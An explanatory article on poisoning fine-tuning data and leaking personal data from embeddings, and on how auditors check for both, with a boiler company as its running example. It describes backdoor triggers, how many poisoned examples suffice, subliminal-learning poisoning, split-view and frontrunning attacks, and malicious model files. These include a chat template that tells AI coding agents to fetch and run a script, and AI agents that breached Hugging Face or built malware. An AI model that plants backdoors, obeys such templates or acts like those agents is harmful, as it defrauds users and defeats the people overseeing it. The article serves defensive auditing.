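# Data poisoning in fine-tuning and personal data in embeddings, and how auditors check for both

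## Fine-tuning pipelines, embeddings and the terms used here

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Few organisations build one themselves. Most train an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset of their own. This further training is called *fine-tuning*, and the original model is called the *base model*. Many organisations also turn the same documents into *embeddings*, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. Software can then search these lists to find the document relevant to a question.

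In both uses, someone can plant data or supply a doctored model so that the finished system misbehaves. Someone can also use the finished system to recover personal details that the organisation thought it had deleted.

### One company and its tickets

A company that sells and repairs boilers, for example, might collect 200,000 support tickets over several years, each with a customer's message and a staff reply. The messages would contain names and addresses, along with other personal details that customers mention, such as an illness, a late wage or the dates of a holiday. If the company runs a program that replaces the names and addresses with placeholders, the result is *cleaned text*, meaning text with its identifiers removed or replaced.

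The company then fine-tunes an assistant on the cleaned text to draft replies the way its staff do. It also indexes the same tickets in a database so that the assistant can look up how staff solved similar faults.

Cleaned text can still hold *personal data*, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Imagine a ticket from the head teacher of an island's only school, who asks to move a repair until after an operation on the 14th. It has no name and no address in it, and half the island could say who wrote it. (Whether such text counts as anonymous in law is a separate matter, with its own tests.)

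### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces the base model. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains that in this stage a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large text collection, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The boiler company does no pretraining and starts with the finished base model.

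Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same kind of prediction but uses pairs of a prompt and a response, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it. Here the customer's message is the prompt and the staff reply is the response. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the reply, given the message and the tokens before it. Written out, the quantity to maximise is a sum over all tickets and all reply tokens:

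Σ log P(reply token | customer's message, earlier reply tokens)

Every ticket adds its own terms to that sum, and no term measures whether a reply is honest, so a planted reply changes the weights in the same way as a real one. The same is true of a reply that contains a phone number, since the surest way to raise its terms is to make that exact number more probable.

Preference data adds a record of which of two answers somebody liked better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models by training a separate reward model to score answers, then adjusting the language model towards high scores. Newer methods can skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Besides paid raters, *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) also mentions upvotes on websites and the verdicts of other AI models as sources of these judgements.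 If the boiler company puts a thumbs-up button under each reply, its customers supply training data every time they press it.

Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a small add-on instead. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes the base model's weights. Beside a large weight matrix W it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses

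W + BA

in place of W. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 numbers, W has about 151 million entries. If B has four columns and A has four rows, they have 98,304 entries between them. B starts out as all zeros, so before the first training step the adapted model is exactly the base model. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues give a saved file of 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the full set of weights.

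The file that holds B and A is called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that adapters are quick to load and to move between machines. This is convenient for the company, but it also makes a bad adapter easy to spread. When the adapter is a separate file, a tester can run the same model with and without it and compare the answers. Many developers add BA into W before release, which leaves no separate file to switch off.

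The company also has to choose where to train its assistant, and one popular option is closing. OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026 that it would restrict the creation of self-serve fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. According to the notice a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start jobs until that date, and models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. A company that begins in December 2026 would therefore probably download an open base model or use another provider. If it downloads a model, it has to trace the model's origin itself.

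### From ticket to embedding

An embedding model is usually a neural network of the same family as the assistant. It splits the ticket into tokens and assigns each token a list of numbers. It then updates each list, layer by layer, with information from the other tokens, so that "bank" near "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" near "payment". Finally, it merges the token lists into one, often by averaging them. This final list has the same length however long the ticket is, commonly several hundred to a few thousand numbers.

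The usual measure of closeness between two such lists is cosine similarity. Multiply the lists position by position, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that embeddings had only three numbers:

- "My boiler is leaking" has the embedding (2, 1, 2).
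- "Water drips from the boiler" has (1, 2, 2).
- "I forgot my password" has (2, −2, −1).

Each of these lists has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For the two leaks, the products are 2, 2 and 4, which add up to 8, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the leaking boiler and the password, the products are 4, −2 and −2, which add up to 0, so the similarity is 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction, so (4, 2, 4) has a similarity of exactly 1 with (2, 1, 2).

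No single position in a real embedding stands for "boiler" or for a surname, which makes it hard to remove personal data from embeddings. A program can find a surname in a ticket and overwrite it, but in the embedding the surname's influence is spread over many numbers and mixed with the influence of everything else in the text.

A *vector database* stores embeddings and returns those closest to a query. When a customer writes in, the company's software embeds the new message, retrieves the closest old tickets and places their text in the assistant's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets the company change what information the assistant can use without retraining it. With 1,024 numbers per ticket at four bytes each, the embeddings of all 200,000 tickets take up about 0.8 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Many vector databases keep the original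 text next to each embedding, so a thief who copies both can read the tickets without having to reconstruct them from the embeddings.

### Attacks on integrity and attacks on confidentiality

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by what the attacker wants. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system produce output that suits the attacker's purpose instead of the owner's, as when the boiler company's assistant steers customers to a fraudulent repair firm. In a privacy compromise, which security engineers call a breach of confidentiality, the attacker gains access to restricted information, such as the training data or the documents behind a retrieval system. An example is a neighbour learning about the head teacher's operation from the same assistant.

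Attacks on integrity often begin with a *poisoned example*, a training example that someone has planted or altered to change what the model learns. This can create a *backdoor*, behaviour that the model shows only when a certain condition is met. The *trigger* is the word, phrase, topic or other feature that activates the backdoor. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe triggers that consist of a long template, a theme or a switch of language, and they advise thinking of a trigger as a pattern. They distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which further training moves the model's behaviour as a whole away from its original safety policy. Because this drift has no trigger, a tester who looks only for triggers would miss it.

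The common measure of a backdoor is the *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts meeting the attack's condition on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If a tester writes 500 such prompts and the assistant recommends the fraudulent firm on 430 of them, the rate is 86%. The tester also needs to measure how often the assistant recommends the firm on ordinary prompts. If that share is also near 86%, the assistant has a serious fault, but the supposed trigger has little to do with it. The attack success rate also doesn't measure how often real customers would meet the condition.

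Among attacks on confidentiality, *membership inference* means working out whether a given record was in a dataset. This can expose personal information. For example, if a dataset contains only the tickets of customers who could not pay, confirming that someone's ticket is in it reveals that they could not pay. *Embedding inversion* means reconstructing all or part of a text from its embedding. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in a widely used list of risks from a non-profit software security foundation, warns that attackers can recover significant amounts of the source information this way.

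An auditor can measure leakage without exposing real people by planting a *canary*, an invented record, in the training dataset. The company might add fifty tickets from invented customers, each with a random reference number, and keep fifty similar tickets out. If the trained assistant produces the planted numbers more readily than the ones it never saw, it has memorised some of its training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that strong canaries may give better estimates of leakage than membership inference alone. However, canaries are designed to stand out, so the result is an imperfect guide to how much ordinary tickets leak.

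Integrity and confidentiality describe an attacker's aims, and one technique can serve both. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under both integrity violations and privacy compromises, because the planted behaviour can be to disclose information.

What an attacker can do depends mostly on what the attacker can touch.

| What the attacker can touch | Who that might be | Against integrity | Against confidentiality |
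| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | A customer who files tickets, or a contractor who edits replies | Plants poisoned examples | Plants examples that make the model repeat other people's records |
| Base model | The publisher of a downloaded model or adapter | Supplies a model with a backdoor already in it | Supplies a model altered to leak what the company later trains it on |
| Query interface | Anyone who can chat with the assistant | Sets off a backdoor that is already there | Tries membership inference, or coaxes out training records |
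| Stored files | An employee, a hosting firm, or a thief with a backup | With write access, swaps the adapter or adds entries to the vector database | With read access, copies the text or inverts the embeddings |

The rows are close to the attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues use. Li and colleagues list training data, weights, shared adapters and fine-tuning services, but leave out people who only send prompts because their subject is attacks that change weights. The wider list, which includes those people, is more useful for an audit. A paying customer, the most ordinary person in the table, already has two of these kinds of access without breaking into anything, because customers write the tickets and talk to the assistant.

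### Why the two problems belong together

Lists of risks tend to put data poisoning and personal data in embeddings in separate categories. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list on August 3, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows data and model poisoning in one category and vector and embedding weaknesses in another. Separating them makes some sense, because the tests have little in common and someone skilled at finding backdoors may know nothing about embedding inversion.

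Each ticket goes into both the training set and the vector database, so a false ticket from a malicious customer can change the assistant's weights and also appear in its prompt as a retrieved document. The definition in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers manipulated pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data. Because both systems use the same tickets, an auditor needs to establish only once where the tickets came from and who could edit them.

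Cleaning also links the two problems, but companies easily expect too much of it. A program that strips out names can miss a poisoned example, which may contain no name, and a poison filter can let through a truthful ticket with a surname in it. Cleaning also changes only the text, not the model or embeddings already computed from it. Call a raw ticket x, its cleaned version c(x), and the embedding function e. If the company embedded its tickets before cleaning them, the database holds e(x), and replacing x with c(x) in the ticket archive doesn't change e(x). If the company cleaned first, the database holds e(c(x)), which can still reflect every detail the cleaning program missed.

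Suppose the company discovers after a year that its program missed surnames typed in lower case. Correcting the ticket archive might take an afternoon. The company would also have to recompute the embeddings of the affected tickets and delete the old ones from the database and every backup. No one can simply delete a surname from the assistant's weights, so the company can either retrain the assistant from the base model or test whether it reveals those surnames and decide how much to trust the result.

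## Where outside data and models enter a pipeline, and how their origin is checked

The boiler company's staff wrote its support replies, but much of the rest of its assistant comes from outside the company. The base model's developer trained it on web pages written by millions of people. Contractors edit the tickets, customers rate the answers, and outside programmers maintain the software that loads the weights. An auditor can follow the data through these entry points in order, and at each one needs to know what an attacker would have to control and which check would reveal a change.

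### Scraped web pages

Developers of base models collect most of their pretraining text from the open web. An attacker who wants to add to it doesn't need a website, because a comment box will do. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then swapped planted comments into stored copies of such pages. The program that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares gives the chance for a page picked at random:

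0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset (enough for a backdoor in one earlier experiment) would have to try about 190,000 random pages. By the same figures, trying only pages with comment sections would cut this to roughly 6,000. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam protection. It also applies to only one set of filters. They ruled out online adverts as a route because the page source that crawlers save doesn't include the advert's text.

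For a poisoning attack to work, the planted text must get into the dataset and its effect must survive any later training. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival brands, such as Citroen over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, planted text making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points. This is mildly good news for companies that fine-tune, but the study tested brand preferences and provides little evidence about backdoors with a trigger.

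The boiler company can't inspect the web pages used to train the base model, but the model's developer can strip out comments or filter them separately, and can compare copies of a page from different dates. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, notes that crawled pages have no trusted original to compare against. It suggests relying on material that appears on many independent sites, and advises organisations that can't vet crawled data to avoid it for now.

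### Public datasets and the $60 estimate

Some public datasets can change after publication without anyone editing them. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption, and users download the images from those addresses themselves. If the owner of a domain lets the registration lapse, anyone can buy the domain and put different images at the same addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) named this split-view poisoning because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content.

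They worked out that $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though their server returned only error pages. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions suited the attack and trained a model on it. This made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of their tests.

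This was a demonstration, but Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of a real attack, meaning domains with both a new owner and new images. They found one in an older dataset of 3.3 million images, which belonged to a domain speculator showing adverts, and none among the LAION-400M domains they sampled.

The $60 figure is out of date, since it rests on domain prices from July 2023. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes that let users detect changed images, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them. The weakness remains, because the check protects only those who switch it on, and Carlini and colleagues list three datasets from 2023 that came out without hashes. The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners still calls the attack a viable threat. It matters less for text datasets distributed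 as complete copies, because buying a domain doesn't change copies already saved.

Complete copies have a different weakness, which Carlini and colleagues called frontrunning. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles. If a vandal edits an article just before the snapshot and a moderator reverses the edit ten minutes later, the snapshot still contains the vandal's version. They estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles, although they edited nothing and expected bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that. The publisher can counter this by copying articles in random order, or by delaying the snapshot to give moderators time to reverse bad edits. On English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reversals that arrive in time from 50% to 90%.

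### Contractors, annotators and customers

NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that developers gather instruction examples and preference ratings from large numbers of people. An attacker can poison this data by using one contractor's login or getting hired as a contractor. OWASP recommends vetting data vendors rigorously, which is sensible but doesn't help when someone steals a password from an honest vendor.

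A record of who wrote what is the more useful check. NSA and its partners ask organisations to digitally sign the original dataset, and each person who changes it to sign the change. If one contractor's replies recommend an unknown repair firm, the company can then find every reply that contractor wrote or changed. Without such a record, it would have to search all 200,000 tickets.

Customers have less access than contractors, but there are many more of them. With enough time, someone needs only a few accounts to promote a bad reply through the thumbs-up button. The agencies advise repeating the checks whenever new user feedback enters the model, and protecting that feedback as strictly as the training data. To follow this advice, the boiler company would link every vote to an account, cap the number of votes per account, and review new feedback before training on it.

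### Text that another model generated

A company with too few examples may ask another model to write more, or to rephrase the ones it has. To poison the results, an attacker would have to control either that model or the text it works from. Rephrasing removes some poison by accident. When Graf and colleagues tested it, the rewrites lost the signal from unnatural material, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived with their meaning intact.

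Rephrasing also makes a poisoned claim harder to trace, since a search for the original wording no longer finds it. The company should therefore keep each generated example with its source text, the prompt, and the exact model version used.

### Downloaded models, adapters and the software that loads them

An attacker who wants to supply a doctored base model needs control of a trusted publisher's account or a name that people will mistake for a trusted publisher's. Adapters make this easier. Li and colleagues explain that the attacker can publish an adapter on a sharing platform, without any access to the victim's training, and wait for others to merge it. NIST warns that backdoors can persist through a user's fine-tuning and through additional safety training, so the company can't count on its own training to remove them.

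Loading a model is also risky because many developers have saved weights as *pickle* files, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes how these files can run arbitrary code when a program opens them. An attacker whose code runs on the training machine has little need for poisoned examples, since they can edit the tickets directly or copy the vector database.

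Safer weight formats leave out executable instructions. The best known, safetensors, contains only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. But a model normally arrives as a folder, and the other files in it can still cause harm. For example, a configuration file may make the loader run custom Python code from the same folder. The company should refuse such code by default and open new models first on an isolated machine.

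The isolation matters because the loader itself may have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three in a library from Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models and datasets. These flaws let a malicious model folder run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported a similar flaw in June.

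### What a matching hash shows

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. For the word "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. Anyone who has the correct hash from a trusted source can therefore check a 100-gigabyte download by hashing it and comparing the two 64-digit values.

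Suppose the boiler company exports its cleaned tickets on March 3 and records the file's hash. On March 9 a contractor with access to the storage changes the phone number in forty replies, so that customers will reach a fraudulent repair firm. The training program recomputes the hash on March 10, gets a different value and stops. The company can't tell from the hash which replies changed, but it can find them by comparing the file with its copy from March 3.

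If the contractor had instead changed the same forty replies in February, inside the ticket system, the company would have exported the false number with everything else and hashed the resulting file on March 3. The two hashes would match on March 10, and training would go ahead. They would also match at every later check if nobody altered the file, because a hash can only reveal changes made after it was computed.

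Public datasets face the same difficulty, because the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed works only if the curator computes each hash before any attack. The COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that a buyer could have bought for under $1,000. A curator who downloads all the images again on release day to hash them could therefore hash some that an attacker has already replaced.

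Hash checks also reject a lot of harmless material. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded an image dataset from 2018 again and compared the new files with the originals. Of the 2.9 million images still online, only 1.1 million matched. Websites often resize or compress images, and any such change produces a new hash. A user who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million images to exclude what may be a handful of bad ones. Text files from a company's own archive don't have this problem, so a mismatch there deserves an investigation.

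### Signatures, bills of materials and logs

A hash on the same web page as the download offers little protection against someone who can edit that page and replace both. A digital signature is safer because the publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces the file can't forge the publisher's signature without the secret key.

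*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common model-signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program lists every file in the model's folder with its hash, then signs the whole list. The list can cover weights, configuration files and datasets, so replacing even a small configuration file makes verification fail.

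Publishers then have to protect their signing keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign models without keeping a key for years. The publisher logs in and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature, so a company can notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name.

Users must check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid, because an impostor can produce a valid signature for a fake model with their own key. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models which signing identity to require. NVIDIA also signs each model version in the OpenSSF format. Dataset signing is less developed, and Sigstore's announcement describes it as a later extension, but the boiler company can already sign its own exports. Like a hash, a signature doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors, because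 a publisher who doesn't know about a backdoor will sign the model that contains it.

A *bill of materials* is an inventory of what went into a system. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the developer ralphbean, distinguishes it from a signature, which covers integrity and authenticity, and from a provenance statement, which describes how the model was built. The boiler company's bill would list the base model, the ticket export, the cleaning program and the training libraries, each with its version and, where possible, its hash. OWASP recommends tools such as CycloneDX for this. The list doesn't prevent poisoning by itself, but if the company learns that a dataset was poisoned, it can find out in minutes which of its models used it. This works only if the supplier has listed its own components honestly and completely.

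Logs fill in what happened between two versions. NSA and its partners ask for a signed ledger of data changes to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any. One common way to build it is to compute each entry's hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

An insider who alters an old entry changes every hash after it, and anyone with an earlier copy of the latest hash will notice. The ledger should record ticket numbers and hashes but not the tickets' text, or the company will have an archive of personal data that it can't delete. A separate log of who read or copied files is useful for leaks, because copying the vector database doesn't change it.

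### What official guidance asks for

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (May 22, 2025) announced joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, intended chiefly for federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance covers hashes, signatures and ledgers, and also suggests that buyers consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to formally certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data.

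That word weakens the certificate, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned data can sign it in good faith. The agencies call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and would like suppliers to support their claims with test results. An auditor should ask for those results before looking at the certificate.

NIST also wants dataset providers to publish hashes and downloaders to check them. It adds that builders can reduce the risk from models by treating them as untrusted components and designing the rest of the application to limit the harm from bad output. For instance, the boiler company could let its software insert phone numbers only from an approved list, whatever number the assistant drafts. This advice is probably more useful to a small company, which has no means of verifying a supplier's promises. Under the OpenSSF specification, which is narrower than either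 document, publishers should sign and users should verify.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The documented attacks on Hugging Face look quite unlike the experiments with expired domains and planted comments. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two models there in pickle files that gave a remote attacker control of the user's computer. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report, according to *nullifAI*, an incident record from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The site's scanner had missed them, partly because of an unusual compression format, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face compromised with malicious AI models*. Both models resembled proofs of concept, so the uploads may have been a trial run.

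Underhill (2026), in *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, reported that an AI agent breached Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes two routes the agent used to get in and how it then moved between internal systems. An intruder with write access to the hub could change both a model and the hash beside it, so it is safer to get the model's expected hash or signing identity from its developer's own website.

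*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes counterfeits of the Qwen2 model that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines in the autumn. One of the most popular counterfeits contained no neural network. On November 24 the security firm JFrog described an AI agent that had published a fake Llama model designed to steal login credentials. The malware ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

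Three days later a project called malspark reported five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) puts their downloads at 2,428. The attackers had altered the chat template, a small script in each file that prepares prompts for the model. Two of the files had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, and their template made every reply begin with a command to launch it. In the other three, the template instructed AI coding agents to fetch and run a script whenever the user typed a certain common phrase.

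The download count overstates the damage, because copies of the two trojan models from before November 26 lacked the template that launched the program. A response to a common phrase fits the definition of a backdoor, but here the trigger was in the template, so an auditor who examined only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Malspark had scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. The five malicious models are a tiny share of these, but a malware scan can't detect backdoors trained into weights, since these contain no program to find. None of these incidents relied on poisoned training examples. That is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, because a credential thief has to send the stolen data somewhere, which gives investigators a trail, while a poisoned support ticket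 can look like any other ticket.

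## How a few poisoned examples change a fine-tuned model

Newer experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data, and that a large dataset is therefore not a good defence in itself. Earlier pretraining experiments measured the amount of poisoned data as a share, such as 0.1%. If a fixed share of 0.1% were needed, a contractor who wants to plant a backdoor in the boiler company's assistant would have to falsify 200 of its 200,000 tickets, and an attacker facing a dataset a hundred times larger would have to falsify 20,000.

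### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. In separate runs, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and they trained each version three times with different random seeds.

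The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50.

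With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. A plausible reason is that the clean text never contained the trigger, so training on it did not weaken the model's learned response to the trigger.

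In a second set of runs, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on a model with 6.9 billion weights that was halfway through pretraining. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch (the group of examples behind a single weight update) made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

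### The same pattern in fine-tuning

For the boiler company, the fine-tuning experiments matter more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula that fits the results is

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For 20 poisoned examples it gives 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. For 50 poisoned examples it gives 86% and 85%. A hundred times more data therefore makes some difference to a weak attack and almost none to a stronger one. The exact formula deserves little trust, since Souly and colleagues point out that many others would fit the same points.

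They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, with the switch to German as the planted behaviour. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If that held for the boiler company, 90 false tickets, or 0.045% of its archive, would be enough to pass 80%. But the number depends on the training settings. When they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. Auditors therefore can't use one safe number for every case, and the figure of 250 applies only to one kind of pretraining attack.

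These backdoors were also specific to their triggers. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of those that contained a similar phrase instead, and all of those that contained neither. A tester who guesses a phrase close to the trigger will therefore usually see the model refuse.

The pretraining results have clear limits. The backdoors produced only gibberish or a change of language, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular situations, needs more examples. The models were far smaller than today's frontier models. The poisoned documents also went straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past filters, which Graf and colleagues found remove most planted comments.

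### What later clean training removes

Backdoors can fade when training continues on clean data. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text only, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had spread the poison through the earlier batches. In the Llama experiments, they trained on the poisoned examples first, and after 100,000 harmless examples the attack success rate was close to zero.

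A small amount of well-chosen data worked much faster. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training cut the rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted. An auditor can't write corrective examples without knowing whether the assistant has learned to switch language or to recommend a fraudulent repair firm.

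Older studies disagree about whether backdoors persist. Souly and colleagues report that in a 2024 Anthropic experiment, backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. In another 2024 study, of models with up to 7 billion weights, backdoors planted in pretraining survived if they made the model produce gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers.

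### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In all of these experiments, clean data either weakened the backdoor or made little difference. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it did the opposite. Their main experiment relies on *subliminal learning*, which other researchers had described earlier. A teacher model with some trait writes data that has no visible connection to the trait, and a student model trained on this data picks up the trait. In the original demonstration, a teacher with a preference for owls passed it on through lists of numbers.

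The effect requires the teacher and the student to start from the same weights, which hints at how it works. An instruction such as "you love owls" shifts the teacher's internal activations, and this slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student with identical weights can reproduce those changes by making the same internal shift, which also gives it the preference for owls.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for users with one particular first name. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the training data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy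 answered in German for 72% of prompts with the chosen name and for none with other names.

The longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the large mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones gave at most 4%. In another test, with the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were. A repeat of that test gave 37% with the same share poisoned, so the height of the peak is uncertain, but the rate rose and then fell both times.

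### A regression that behaves the same way

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. Let t be the part of the trait that it attributes to the task and g the part that it attributes to the name. The best fit minimises

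nₚ(1 − t − g)² + q·n꜀·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the nₚ poisoned examples, where task and name together should account for the whole trait. The second is the error on the n꜀ clean examples, which contain the task but neither the name nor the trait. The number q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The last two terms are the penalty. The task fills the whole prompt and the name is one word, so a small coefficient is enough to attribute the trait to the task. This makes a much smaller than c.

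Setting the derivatives with respect to t and g to zero and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

The paper's illustrative constants are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, g = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, and t is about 0.96, so the student attributes almost everything to the number task. An ordinary chat prompt contains no number task, so the German never appears. With 100,000 clean lists and q = 1, the last term in the denominator shrinks from 30 to 0.015. Then g = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76, and t falls to 0.01, because the clean lists have ruled out the task as the explanation and left only the name.

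The table compares this formula with what Clarke and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B.

| Poisoned lists | Other training examples | g in the formula | German replies to the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | None | 0.03 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 clean lists | 0.76 | 72% |
| 100,000 | None | 0.03 | At most 4% |
| 10,000 | 20,000 unrelated instructions | 0.03 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 clean lists | 0.25 | 18% |
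| 400 | 100,000 clean lists | 0.21 | 0% |

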